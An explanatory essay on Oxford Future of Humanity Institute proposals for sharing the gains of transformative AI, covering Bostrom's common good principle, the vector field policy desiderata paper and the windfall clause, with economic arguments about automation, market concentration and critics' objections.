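# Oxford proposals for sharing the gains of transformative AI: the common good principle, the vector field desiderata and the windfall clause

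## The Oxford researchers and the prospect they were planning for

Between 2014 and 2020, researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) made three linked proposals about who should gain if artificial intelligence makes the world enormously richer. The common good principle is the moral norm that people should develop machines far more capable than themselves only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The vector field approach is a method for working out how policy should shift if such machines are coming, whatever one's starting political views. The windfall clause is a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large.

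The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the common good principle in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) introduced the vector field approach in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a working paper that they revised in 2018 and published in 2020 as a chapter of an Oxford University Press book. The windfall clause came in January 2020 with *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a six-author report that described how a company could bind itself to donate and why American law would let it.

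### The institute and the authors

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, at first for three years, to study what its members called big-picture questions for civilization. The fullest account is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* by Sandberg (2024), an insider who warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. In the early years FHI's small staff worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement, the use of drugs or genetics to improve people's abilities. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risks, threats that could wipe out humanity or ruin its long-term potential. The chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*, a bestseller. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, later gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and FHI grew to about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic.

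By then its members had concluded that solving the technical problem of AI safety might not be enough, because companies and governments would still have to develop and use safe systems responsibly. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to build a team to work on that question. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, dates its founding to a research group he had started at Yale in 2016, and it became an Oxford centre in 2018. Its annual report for 2020 listed nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators.

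Six people wrote the windfall report. Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author, took his law degree at Harvard in 2019. Carrick Flynn, who also co-wrote the vector field paper, had a law degree from Yale. Bostrom recalled that Flynn started as a volunteer doing the lowest-level office tasks. He became the centre's founding assistant director. Jade Leung had just finished an Oxford doctorate on how control over aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography changed hands as those technologies matured. Peter Cihon had written about technical standards for AI, and Ben Garfinkel was a doctoral student in international relations. Dafoe was the sixth author. Several of them were already leaving the university. GovAI's 2020 report listed O'Keefe at OpenAI, an AI company that had also helped to fund the windfall research.

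GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit, with Garfinkel as director. Sandberg attributes the departure to restrictions that the Faculty of Philosophy imposed. Dafoe was also moving to the AI company DeepMind at the time, and the university would not let him hold both posts. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) stayed at Oxford and shrank. According to its closing statement, the faculty froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The university's public statement, as quoted in the forum post *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, credited FHI with an important contribution and called the closure a difficult decision. The person who posted it called it a "non-statement".

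### What the authors assumed

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term refers only to effects, so a large collection of specialised systems could qualify. *Superintelligence* is general AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive ability in almost every field. Bostrom and colleagues added an economic condition to their definition, that the machines be able to bring about revolutionary advances across many sectors, much faster than civilization changes today.

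They pictured the transition roughly as follows. Someone develops cheap, generally intelligent machines that can do almost all human work, including scientific research. Early versions help design better ones, possibly in a rapid chain that researchers call an intelligence explosion. Other technologies then advance faster, and economic growth speeds up, "plausibly by several orders of magnitude". An economy growing at 3% a year, about the recent world rate, doubles in 23 years. At ten times that rate it doubles in under three years, and at a hundred times in six months.

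Bostrom and colleagues assumed that superintelligence would arrive this century. They said they had not offered sufficient evidence for this, and invited doubters to read the paper as an intellectual exercise. They noted in passing that many AI researchers took the prospect seriously. In the surveys they cited, a majority of the field expected human-level machine intelligence by 2050 or 2060, and a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that. FHI researchers ran or helped to run these surveys, but Sandberg himself reports little consensus among the experts and good reason to doubt their answers as forecasts. He adds that later surveys have mostly produced earlier dates.

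O'Keefe and colleagues made a weaker assumption, calling a windfall "unlikely, but not implausible". Because a company would owe large sums only if it earned extreme profits, the proposal does not require a forecast that a windfall will happen, only a high enough probability to make a promise worthwhile. It also does not depend on a definition of superintelligence, because the suggested trigger is yearly profits of at least 1% of gross world product, the total yearly output of the world.

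Slow progress in AI would make these proposals less urgent without refuting them. A more direct challenge is that powerful AI might arrive and its gains might spread widely without any special arrangement. O'Keefe and colleagues gave an economic argument against this, in which machines replace workers, income moves from wages to the owners of capital, and a few companies collect much of what the owners receive.

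### From workers to machines

Machines have displaced workers for two centuries without causing large and lasting unemployment, because employers kept finding new uses for human labour. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted this but argued that AI could break the pattern. A weaver replaced by a loom can learn another trade. If an AI system could do nearly every task better than people, it could also take over that next trade, perhaps before the weaver had finished retraining. They called the result unemployability, meaning that people could be willing to work and invest in their skills, yet machines could do any work they offered more cheaply.

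How far this goes depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers swap one input for another when relative prices change. With an elasticity of 2, a 1% fall in the price of machines relative to wages leads employers to use about 2% more machines per worker. The dividing line is 1. Take a made-up economy that spends $100 on machines for every $100 it pays in wages, and let machines become ten times cheaper relative to workers:

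| Elasticity of substitution | Machines per worker, compared with before | Spending on machines per $100 of wages | Wages as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | $32 | 76% |
| 1 | 10 times | $100 | 50% |
| 2 | 100 times | $1,000 | 9% |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 0.5, employers cannot use many more machines without more workers, so workers become the scarce input and their share of income rises. If it is 2, employers shift heavily to machines and the wage share falls sharply.

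Pay can still rise while the wage share collapses. O'Keefe and colleagues do not clearly separate the two in their footnote, where they say that wages rise when the elasticity is below 1 and that the wage *share* falls when it is above 1. In the standard production function behind the table, with the number of workers fixed and an elasticity of 2, output grows about 30-fold and each worker's pay about 5.5-fold. Workers are much better off than before but much poorer relative to the owners of the machines. Whether that is a problem depends on how much one minds inequality in itself.

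Pay would fall outright only if machines could do whole jobs at low cost. If a machine can do an accountant's whole job for $5 a day, no client has a financial reason to pay a human accountant more than about $5 a day. O'Keefe and colleagues mostly have this kind of near-complete automation in mind when they write about unemployability. Even then, the ceiling on wages depends on what the machine costs to run. If chips or electricity stayed scarce, machine time could stay expensive, which would keep human pay up. Bostrom and colleagues also allowed for an exception where customers specifically want human work, such as handmade goods.

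The best-known estimate of how many jobs are exposed to automation came from a sister programme at Oxford, where Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that automation might put 47% of jobs at risk. Sandberg calls the claim "widely cited (and misunderstood)". It concerns which jobs machines could potentially take over, not how many people will lose work. O'Keefe and colleagues did not rely on any such estimate. They acknowledged that experts disagree about AI's net effect on employment, and based their case on a nontrivial chance of substantial and persistent harm.

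### From wages to owners, and from many owners to a few firms

If income moves from wages to capital, inequality rises as long as fewer people own capital than earn wages. Suppose the richest tenth of a country own 70% of its capital and earn 30% of its wages. They receive 46% of national income when wages make up 60% of it, and 62% when wages make up 20%, even if nobody's holdings change. The argument could fail if capital ownership were spread evenly, because a falling wage share would then no longer make the rich richer relative to everyone else.

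A rising capital share would not by itself produce a windfall on the scale that O'Keefe and colleagues imagined, since thousands of competing businesses could split the income from capital. They expected a few winners because AI may be a natural oligopoly, an industry in which costs and technology favour a handful of sellers even without collusion. Software is expensive to develop and cheap to copy. A program that costs $1 billion to build costs $1,000 per customer if a million people use it and $10 if a hundred million do, so the biggest seller can undercut everyone else. Network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it, also favour the biggest sellers.

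They added an argument specific to machine learning. If a system can apply what it learned in one domain to another, then medical data, for example, becomes useful to a company that sells legal software, and companies benefit from keeping related databases and tasks in-house. Economists call this an economy of scope, and it favours companies large enough to work in many fields at once. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues noted that a small number of firms already had exceptional access to talent, data and computing power.

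The researchers acknowledged that things could turn out differently. AI skills might prove hard to transfer between domains, in which case AI could produce a separate monopoly in each industry, with no company dominating all of them. Algorithms might need less data, or privacy law might limit how much anyone can collect. They wrote that economists were far from consensus.

Another gap matters more for the windfall clause. Large cost advantages bring large profits only if rivals cannot catch up. Where several companies sell near-identical AI, competition pushes prices down towards cost, and the gains go to customers as cheaper goods and services. AI could then transform the economy without any single firm earning 1% of world output. So the case for a windfall depends heavily on lasting market power, the step for which the authors claimed the least certainty.

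For the same reason, the revenue of AI companies alone is a poor test of the argument. The windfall report defines profits as income before income taxes, and a company can multiply its sales while spending even more on chips and staff. Better evidence would be margins that stay high after competitors have released comparable systems, together with a falling share of national income going to wages in the industries that use AI most. On its website in 2026, GovAI, where the researchers' successors work, still lists as research questions how AI is currently affecting labour markets, growth and competition, and what information governments and companies could collect to find out.

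O'Keefe and colleagues thought the consequences would be worse between countries than within them. Poor countries have often industrialised by offering cheap labour, which loses its appeal once machines do the same work for less. If rich countries automated first and their own workers lost income, those countries might also buy less from poorer ones. The researchers argued that ordinary taxation would not fix this because taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the state that collects them. Even if that state taxed the winning companies heavily, most of the world could still get nothing, so the proposals address humanity as a whole.

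## The common good principle

Bostrom's common good principle, the earliest of the three proposals, is a single sentence on page 254 of *Superintelligence*. The principle is that superintelligence "should be developed only for the benefit of all of humanity and in the ...". It comes from a discussion of collaboration between AI developers in chapter 14. Bostrom offered it as a moral norm that people and organisations could adopt voluntarily before any law or treaty existed. He acknowledged that it was vague and that somebody would eventually have to turn it into specific requirements that outsiders could check.

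### What the words require

The word "only" in the principle has to concern where the gains go, since Bostrom wrote that commercial incentives were compatible with it. He gave the example of a windfall clause, which would leave all but extreme profits with a firm's shareholders. If "only" excluded every private motive, a researcher who hoped for a prize or an investor who hoped for a return would be in breach, and hardly anyone could work on the technology. Developers may therefore act for private reasons and collect ordinary rewards, but they may not build superintelligence so that one company or country can keep most of what it yields.

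The phrase "all of humanity" specifies who must benefit but not by how much. A project that paid each of its thousand investors $100 million a year and gave everybody else one extra dollar would satisfy the literal wording, because everyone would be better off. Bostrom's own examples were more generous, such as distributing windfalls evenly or by some other universal moral criterion. The phrase also gives no way to handle risk. If a project had a 95% chance of making everybody rich and a 5% chance of killing everybody, some people would call it a benefit to humanity and others would want nothing to do with it, and both groups could cite the principle.

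The word "humanity" in the 2014 principle leaves out animals and AI systems that might have feelings. In the vector field paper, Bostrom and colleagues set a goal of universal benefit that covers everybody alive when superintelligence arrives and anybody else its arrival could harm. Bostrom has since moved away from a purely human focus. In a later draft, *AI creation and the cosmic host*, he considers the possibility that powerful beings elsewhere in the cosmos have norms of their own, and argues that promoting only the welfare of humans and other life on Earth may be objectionable and unwise. This view is compatible with the 2014 principle if the principle's "only" bans private capture, because developers could benefit every human and still consider other beings, but not if "only" means that nobody except humans may count.

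"Widely shared ethical ideals" is the hardest phrase to apply. People agree more easily on abstract ideals than on how to act on them. Nearly everyone objects to needless suffering, for example, but people disagree about whether farming animals for meat causes it. Wide agreement can also be mistaken. Bostrom and colleagues point out that laws against cruelty to animals once struck many people as silly, so developers who served only the widely shared ideals of that period might have ignored animals altogether. In his research agenda *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) asked which values humanity would want its institutions to pursue, and which it would want them to pursue if people understood themselves and the world better. The answers could differ, and the principle gives developers no way to choose between them.

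### The argument for stating a norm early

In March 2015 an online reading group worked through Bostrom's section on collaboration. Its discussion guide, *Superintelligence 28*, and Bostrom's own text give an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Collaboration between developers would make the arrival of superintelligence safer and its results fairer.
2. Formal collaboration is premature while few people take the prospect seriously.
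3. People can state a moral norm early, without formal agreements and without speeding up AI, and an early start gives the norm more time to become entrenched.
4. So people who work on machine intelligence should state the norm now.

The safety half of the opening premise rests on what Bostrom called a race dynamic, in which developers cut safety work in order to finish first. If two companies are level and careful testing would take six months, a company that tests alone expects to lose, so both skip the tests even though each would prefer that both tested. Collaborators would not face that pressure. They could also share ideas about safety and move more slowly, which would give everyone else time to respond, and conflict over the lead would do less damage.

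Bostrom thought compromise over fairness might be easier than people expect, because extra wealth matters less the more one already has. Someone with $10 million gains little from another million, so the rich could give up a lot without noticing. He added that this might become less true if money could buy decades more life, rather than just entertainment that nobody has time to enjoy, because people might then keep wanting more of it.

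### Brundage's doubts about collaboration

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who later worked at FHI and OpenAI, contributed a critical comment to the guide. He agreed with much of the section but thought that many of Bostrom's proposals depended on low recalcitrance. Recalcitrance is Bostrom's word for how strongly a system resists improvement. When it is low, a little extra effort makes the system much more capable, so a small group could suddenly pull far ahead. A highly secretive international project makes some sense then, but much less if building AI is a long, incremental process.

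Brundage also doubted that Bostrom's simple model of a race matched reality. He accepted that companies and governments race all the time and were already racing in AI, but he thought safety and capability might not conflict as the model assumes. Many researchers may care about safety for its own sake, and customers may prefer careful companies. If the field moved towards systems that work closely with people over long periods, a system might have to be safe to be useful at all. Finally, he argued that "AI" is too broad a category for deciding who should collaborate on what, because the need for collaboration depends on which of many very different kinds of system researchers choose to build.

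Another member of the reading group replied that Brundage's points had little practical importance. This reader argued that most of the good anyone can do lies in cases where incentives encourage bad behaviour, so people should prepare for those cases even if markets might sometimes help. That is a fair defence of the principle, because stating a norm takes little effort and an easy precaution is worth taking against an unlikely danger. It is a much weaker defence of the more demanding schemes in the same chapter. Bostrom thought an international project might need almost total isolation from the outside world, and security that strict would be close to infeasible.

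The case for collaboration grows stronger as the cost of safety rises, but nobody knew that cost when Dafoe set out the range of opinion in 2018. Some thought developers could reliably prevent catastrophe for 1% to 10% of the cost of building a system, in which case they would gain little by skipping the work unless the race were extremely close. Others expected 10% to 100%, and pessimists expected safety to cost more than the system itself. The guide also corrects the idea that racers would spend nothing on safety. A team gains nothing by winning control of a ruined world, so many models of the race predict some safety, but less than everyone would like.

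Joint development also has drawbacks. One participant, a software developer, said that the best software comes from small teams who know each other well, and that an international project sounded likely to run late and over budget. The developer suggested having one team write the code while outside teams examined it for flaws, which would provide some of the safety benefit without a joint project. Bostrom also warned that collaborating on development might not lead to a cooperative world afterwards. If one project would by default get far enough ahead to run the world, less collaboration could leave a single authority able to settle disputes, whereas partners who advance together could end up as several competing powers.

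### From collaboration to a norm about sharing

A company could follow the common good principle without collaborating with anyone, but the principle can also encourage collaboration, because sharing the gains reduces what a company loses by coming second. Suppose two rivals each expect superintelligence to be worth $100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. If both trust the winner to hand over $45, the winner ends with $55 and the loser with $45, so winning is worth only $10 more than losing instead of $100 more. Each company then has less reason to skip safety tests. But if each doubts the other's promise, losing is as bad as before and the pressure to race returns.

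The premise that formal collaboration is premature applied to a particular time. Bostrom saw that people have most reason to agree while nobody knows who will win, but that hardly anybody thinks the subject worth an agreement at that stage. By 2018, Dafoe reported that leaders of governments and companies were already asking for policy advice, although scholars still paid the subject negligible attention. Once governments take superintelligence seriously, there is less reason to settle for a moral norm. Bostrom expected the principle to become more formal over time, with responsible individuals and organisations adopting it voluntarily at first, a wider group endorsing it later, and legislators and diplomats then writing it into law and treaties.

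### Whether an unenforced norm binds anybody

The premise that a norm will become entrenched is the weakest of the three. One reader in the 2015 discussion said that everyone would favour the common good principle before superintelligence existed, but that whoever gained the lead would be unlikely to share with competitors or enemies. The reader proposed tying developers together so early and so closely that none could cheat. On that view, Bostrom had the order wrong, because the norm would have no effect unless formal ties were already in place.

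Dafoe's account of international norms supports part of the objection. He described a norm as a rough mutual understanding of which observable actions are unacceptable and what sanctions will follow. The common good principle specifies neither. Until the gains arrived, a company that secretly planned to keep everything would look exactly like one that planned to share, and by then it might be too powerful to punish. Signing up also requires little of a company, so outsiders can learn very little from a signature about what the signatory will do.

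Such a norm can still constrain a company. Engineers who joined because of its promise can resign or speak out if managers abandon it. Journalists and shareholders can quote the promise, and a legislator who wants to make it compulsory can start from its text. These pressures work only while the company needs its staff, its investors and the protection of the law. They also take time, so Brundage's question about recalcitrance matters here too. If AI improves slowly, governments could add enforcement before any developer gets far ahead. An unenforced norm is least likely to secure sharing if one developer leaps ahead within weeks, which is also when sharing matters most.

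### Three hard cases

A firm can comply with the principle while selling AI at a profit, but it must also make sure that people who cannot pay gain, for example by offering free access or giving money away. A service that costs $20 a month, or $240 a year, would take about a third of the income of somebody living on $700 a year, who would get little out of it. Customers may benefit greatly and shareholders may earn a good return in the meantime. The principle sets no limit on that return, and a firm could argue for years about whether its profits had become excessive.

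A state that builds superintelligence and shares the gains only with its citizens breaks the principle, however equally it treats them, because even the most populous country has less than a fifth of the world's people. Bostrom suggested that states could agree that if any one state's output exceeded some very high fraction of the world total, such as 90%, it would distribute the excess evenly to everybody. This rule guards against one country taking almost everything, but a state could follow it and still fall far short of the principle. A state with 5% of the world's people and 95% of its income would give up 5% of world income, a small part of which would return to its own citizens. The other 95% of humanity would end up with just under 10% of world income, and the average citizen of the rich state would still have about 176 times as much as the average foreigner. A state with 89% of world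 income would owe nothing.

The common good principle is hardest to apply to a project that benefits everyone but consults nobody. A small team might build superintelligence in secret, use it to cure most diseases and then pay an equal dividend to every person alive. The team would have acted for the benefit of all humanity, but it is debatable whether it would have served widely shared ethical ideals. Consent and self-government are among those ideals, and the team would have ignored both and exposed billions of people to a risk they had not accepted. Its members could reply that relief from disease and poverty is an ideal with even wider support. Bostrom offered no ranking of ideals that would settle the argument. In the vector field paper, he and his co-authors treated sharing as a feature of the outcome, and consent, participation, legitimacy and accountability as features of the process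 by which people decide. The separation makes sense because an unfair process can produce a fair result, and vice versa.

### How the principle differs from claims about control and about AI's values

A company, a government, an international agency or a thousand independent laboratories could each comply with the common good principle. It is therefore a different claim from the argument about who should be allowed to build advanced AI that some readers found in Bostrom's book. One of them, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015), described Bostrom in a review also titled *Superintelligence* as arguing for heavy regulation, and perhaps for restricting development to a small set of government-approved researchers.

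Who has control still affects how likely compliance is. Bostrom and colleagues discussed a related goal, that values which need few resources to satisfy should get at least a tiny share once society is extremely rich. They noted that this could happen if many actors with different values each kept some influence over the future, or if one enormously powerful actor happened to be generous. Relying on one actor is riskier. If that actor has a 50% chance of being generous, the chance of getting nothing is one in two. With ten such actors deciding independently, the chance that all ten refuse is about one in a thousand. Real actors would influence each other, though, so the true gain would be smaller, and ten rival developers might also race.

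The principle also doesn't settle which values an AI system should have. Dafoe listed the orthogonality thesis, the claim that people could use intelligent systems to pursue any set of values, among the main insights of AI safety research. So developers who sincerely meant to help everyone could make a technical mistake and build a machine that pursued something harmful. The principle wouldn't help them, because they need a technical solution. A selfish owner who built a perfectly obedient machine and used it to get rich would violate the principle. The phrase about ethical ideals also doesn't require developers to program those ideals into a machine. A team could build a system that only answers scientific questions and use the answers to serve widely shared ideals.

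### What Dafoe's 2018 agenda carried on

Dafoe's agenda, a survey of open questions, does not name the common good principle. But he recommends chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, where the principle appears, as one of four chapters that give an overview of the field. He also defines the goal of AI governance in similar terms, as raising the odds that the people who build and use advanced AI are able and motivated to do so for the benefit of humanity.

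The closest parallel is in Dafoe's section on ideal governance, which asks what people would build if they could cooperate well enough. He wrote that an international coalition on AI should ideally have "some constitutional commitment to a common good". It would also need ways to assure its members that it was well governed and show everyone else that it posed no threat. Like Bostrom, he wanted people to settle principles early, while the stakes were still fairly low. He thought people might already be able to commit collectively to redistributing future wealth, partly because nobody yet knew who would own it.

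He went further than Bostrom in explaining how a norm might gain force. International cooperation, he wrote, often begins with norms, moves to weak treaties between a few countries and ends with institutions. For AI he described four possible institutions of increasing strength. The weakest would set safety standards. The second would also verify compliance and authorise states to punish violations. The third would enforce the rules itself, and the strongest would control the dangerous technology directly and hold a monopoly on it. All four deal with safety and racing, and none would collect or distribute money, so they would enforce a different promise from the one Bostrom had proposed.

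Dafoe was not optimistic that states would get that far. He listed conditions that make agreements more likely and judged that AI met several of them less well than other subjects did, because states would struggle to agree on what compliance meant, to verify it quickly, and to limit both the temptation to cheat and the damage from others' cheating. In favor of agreement, he cited the enormous shared gains from cooperation, if governments came to see them, and relations between China and the West, which he considered cooperative compared with earlier arms races.

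It is hard to say how much of this descends from the common good principle. "Common good" is an old phrase in politics, so Dafoe's use of it is weak evidence of a link. The shared reasoning about early commitment is better evidence, but for the point about redistributing wealth he cited the vector field paper and not the 2014 book. He called ideal governance the least developed part of the agenda, and of the field as a whole. The agenda contained no threshold, list of beneficiaries or draft text for a commitment, so the sharpening Bostrom had asked for remained undone.

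## The vector field approach and its efficiency goals

Disagreement about ethics is a problem for the common good principle, and Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn designed the vector field approach to be useful despite it. They asked how a person's policy views should change if superintelligence were coming, whatever those views are now. Some other writers on policy start from a moral or political theory. They either argue that it is correct and work out what it implies, or assume it without defending it and see what follows, perhaps repeating the exercise with rival theories.

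In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space, like the wind arrows on a weather map. Here each point is a political position, and its arrow shows which way and how far someone who holds that position should move. People who disagree about what policy should be may still agree on which way it should shift.

### How the method works

Let X be the emphasis that a person thinks governments should give to some objective today, and let Y be the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. The function f_Y maps X to the emphasis that the same person, with the same values, should want governments to give that objective under Y.

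Bostrom and colleagues illustrated this with economic equality. Suppose a libertarian rates equality at 1 out of 10, because she thinks the state should only relieve extreme poverty, and an egalitarian rates it at 7 (the numbers are invented). If machines then take over nearly all paid work, hardly anybody without capital can earn a living. The libertarian had tolerated large income gaps partly because poor people could work their way up, and now they can't. The egalitarian sees the gaps he already disliked grow wider. If f adds 2 points to every rating, the libertarian moves to 3 and the egalitarian to 9, so both want more redistribution than before but are still 6 points apart.

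The shape of f matters most at the extremes. A strict libertarian who regards all redistributive taxation as theft rates equality at 0. If f adds 2 points, his rating rises to 2, but he seems to have no reason to move, because mass unemployment does not make theft acceptable on his view. If f multiplies ratings instead, he stays at 0. Bostrom and colleagues mention addition as one simple form, but multiplication better fits one of their later examples, in which a planner who cares nothing for animals never restricts factory farming, however rich society becomes. A shared direction is therefore plausible only among people who already give the objective some weight.

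The function can also change what the objective means, since some kinds of inequality may stop mattering while others become more important. For instance, income gaps might matter less once everybody can afford good food and medicine, while gaps in control over the machines might matter more.

### When the method gives an answer

The method is useful only if f follows a pattern that analysts can describe without going through the ideologies one by one. If AI gave libertarians a reason to move up by 2, egalitarians a reason to move down by 3 and Christian democrats no reason to move at all, f would be "nothing more than a lookup table". Analysts would then have to go back to defending one theory or working through several. Bostrom and colleagues claimed to have found some patterns, but did not claim that every policy question has one.

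*(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, interprets this condition to mean only that facts matter separately from values. A commenter replied that facts must also matter to different people in a shared way. If robots nursed the elderly cheaply and well, someone who cares mainly about consumption would see a gain, while someone who cares mainly about dignity and relationships might see a loss. The commenter is right, and agreement about the facts in that case would not settle which way policy should move.

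A recommendation must also be universalizable, meaning that people would still want it if everyone followed it. Superintelligence might give two countries stronger reasons to harm each other, which an analyst could sum up as "put greater emphasis on attacking each other". Bostrom and colleagues excluded advice of this kind because nobody would want everyone to follow it. The test also excludes advice to race, since no AI company wants all the others to skip safety work.

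### Four goals and where they come from

Bostrom and colleagues grouped their desiderata under efficiency, allocation, population and process, and did not claim that the list was complete. The efficiency goals concern the size of the gains, regardless of who receives them. An outcome is inefficient if another possible outcome would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. People usually want efficiency anyway, so Bostrom and colleagues had to explain why superintelligence should make people care about it more.

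**Expeditious progress** calls for policies that make it very likely that people eventually develop safe superintelligence and use it to create new wealth, and that they do so soon enough for people alive now to benefit. The goal is based on the scale of the technological opportunity. Superintelligent machines could speed up research until civilization approached the most productive technology feasible. Part of the growth would be outward, as self-replicating spacecraft settled other star systems, and part would be inward, in health, lifespan and quality of experience. Bostrom and colleagues cite estimates of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars, enough for something like 10³⁵ human lives if no other civilization is in the way.

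**AI safety** is a goal because superintelligence could destroy humanity, a risk that the vector field paper says might well not be very small. The paper calls for techniques that make a system behave as its developers intend without excessive cost, delay or loss of performance, and for conditions that encourage developers to use them. It would judge a policy partly by how much good-quality effort the policy brings to safety work.

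**Conditional stabilization** is the goal that, if only drastic measures can prevent a catastrophe, somebody takes them in time. The need could arise because people fail to coordinate. AI developers might race, or countries might attract business by allowing firms to mistreat digital workers. In the extreme case, superintelligence would help somebody invent a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build, perhaps using biotechnology or nanotechnology. Preventing catastrophe might require the option of global surveillance or of strictly suppressing dangerous knowledge. It might also require a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

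Bostrom had already listed conditional stabilization as a "desired property" in January 2017, in slides titled *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*. He estimated that the leading developer might be a couple of years ahead of its nearest follower if developers shared little, a few months ahead if they shared a lot, and level if they shared everything. Openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits, but a developer without a lead can't stop for extra safety work, or run its system in a slower and safer way, without falling behind. Bostrom recommended openness for the time being and preparation for a later stage in which trusted leading groups would coordinate their research, be able to withhold results until sharing was safe, and credibly commit to sharing benefits and influence. This commitment connects stabilization to who gains,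 because outsiders have less reason to resist a concentrated lead if they trust the leaders to share.

**Non-turbulence** is the goal that political systems keep order, adapt and soften the disruption caused by such fast and large change. Agreements might break down, and governments might rush through bad rules or find that good ones were already out of date. The authors expected more trouble between countries than within them, because international institutions are weaker and often need years or decades to agree on norms. If the world economy doubled every year, a treaty that took five years to negotiate would come into force in an economy 32 times as large as when talks began.

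### Speed against safety

The paper partly avoids a conflict between safety and speed by defining safety in terms of techniques that do not cause excessive delay. If no such techniques exist, somebody has to choose between an earlier transition and a safer one. Bostrom and colleagues noted that this choice could depend heavily on how much people care about their own survival. Medicine might overcome ageing soon after superintelligence arrives, so even a year's delay could mean that some people die before they can benefit.

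In a hypothetical case, superintelligence could arrive today with a 10% risk of killing everybody or in a year with a 9% risk, and those who survive its arrival would no longer die of old age. The yearly death rates are rough figures for rich countries.

| Age now | Chance of dying within a year | Chance of surviving if it arrives today | Chance of surviving if it arrives in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
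| 30 | 0.1% | 90% | 90.9% |
| 60 | 1% | 90% | 90.1% |
| 80 | 5% | 90% | 86.5% |

If they care only about survival, a 30-year-old should want the delay, a 60-year-old should hardly mind either way, and an 80-year-old should oppose it. Someone who gives full weight to future generations should want it far more than the 30-year-old does. With 10³⁵ possible lives at stake, one percentage point of risk is worth 10³³ lives, compared with the roughly 60 million people who die in a year. Bostrom and colleagues added that people who care little about the later years of a very long life might prefer to postpone superintelligence until they were close to death, because its arrival could briefly raise the risk of dying.

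Everyone in the example has reason to care more about both speed and safety than they would with an ordinary technology, so they share a direction on each goal taken separately. But they have no shared direction on whether to wait another year, which is the question a government would actually face. The answer depends on each person's age and values, so the analyst again needs a separate answer for each combination of the two. The paper acknowledges part of this when it states that the balance between eventual and early benefits depends on an actor's values.

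Other goals conflict too. Fast progress adds to turbulence, and governments that each hoped to be the one to stabilize the world might race to do it first.

### How neutral the method is

Bostrom and colleagues aimed to be "somewhat neutral" between common moral views, ideologies and private interests "amongst influential actors". This neutrality is limited because it doesn't extend to unusual views or to the interests of people without influence.

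The choice of circumstances also brings in contested views. Leaving stars unsettled wastes an opportunity if it is good to create more happy people, but many people see nothing wrong with leaving a possible person uncreated. They can still accept the part of the expeditious progress goal that concerns living people. People who would prefer that superintelligence never be built have more to object to, because the goal calls for policy to bring about its eventual development. A more neutral goal would have covered only how to handle the transition to superintelligence if it happens.

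Conditional stabilization is harder to defend as neutral. Almost everybody would choose surveillance over extinction, but the means of stabilization have to exist before the emergency does. Bostrom and colleagues suggested strengthening existing global institutions step by step. They added that the goal could involve favouring paths of development that give some actor a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate everybody else. Such an actor could decide for itself whether a catastrophe threatened, and could use its power even when none did.

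A system of control might cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1% but have a 5% chance of becoming a permanent dictatorship. Someone who thinks such a dictatorship is a tenth as bad as extinction should accept the system, while someone who thinks it is half as bad should refuse it. So two people who agree on the facts can want policy to move in opposite directions.

The goal passes the universalizability test only because it doesn't name the actor. American and Chinese officials could agree that somebody should be able to prevent a catastrophe while each rejecting the other for the role. Changing the goal to "be the one with the decisive advantage" would encourage a race. The paper says only that stabilization "might" need such measures. The otherwise sympathetic LessWrong reader found global surveillance "terrible on the face of it" and suspected that there were more granular ways to think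 about it.

### Whether the circumstances are special

The philosopher John Symons, in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reviewed the book that contains the vector field paper. He called the paper fascinating but suggested that parts of it relied on unrealistically optimistic predictions that superintelligence was imminent. This is not quite fair, since the paper assumes only that superintelligence will arrive this century. His more important point is that many of the same issues, including existential risk, the allocation of resources and the pace of change, arise "singularity or not". He compared the scenario to the state of nature in early modern political philosophy, a fable that helps people think.

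If he is right, the circumstances are less special than the method requires. The paper's definition offers an answer, because it includes circumstances that would occur elsewhere to a lesser degree. But then a moderate AI boom should produce a moderate shift in policy, and the paper would need to explain how the shift grows with the size of the change. The LessWrong reader thought that the technical details of AI mattered most to the efficiency and population goals, and expected the allocation and process goals to apply to any technological revolution. Even the efficiency goals differ in this respect, since steam power also caused turbulence but did not threaten to wipe out humanity.

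A commenter on the same summary doubted that governments could pursue such goals. The commenter argued that a team expecting either immortality or extinction within five years will not care much about prison, and that an inspector with a checklist could not tell a safe project from a dangerous one that also writes long papers about safety. This is a serious problem for detailed regulation but a weaker objection to cruder measures. The commenter conceded that ordering the police to destroy AI chips would affect progress.

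### From the 2016 paper to the 2018 version

The abstract of the first version, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* (2016), already described the desiderata as considerations that deserve more weight in AI policy than in other policy, but it did not mention a vector field. According to the LessWrong summary, the 2016 text alluded to the method only lightly, and the 2018 revision put it in the title and the body and substantially rewrote the opening. The revision also renamed the heading "Mode" as "Process" and replaced its one goal, "Responsibility and wisdom", with three. One reader, who had not compared the versions section by section, wondered whether the authors had added the method because people kept trying to read the paper as a defence of particular values.

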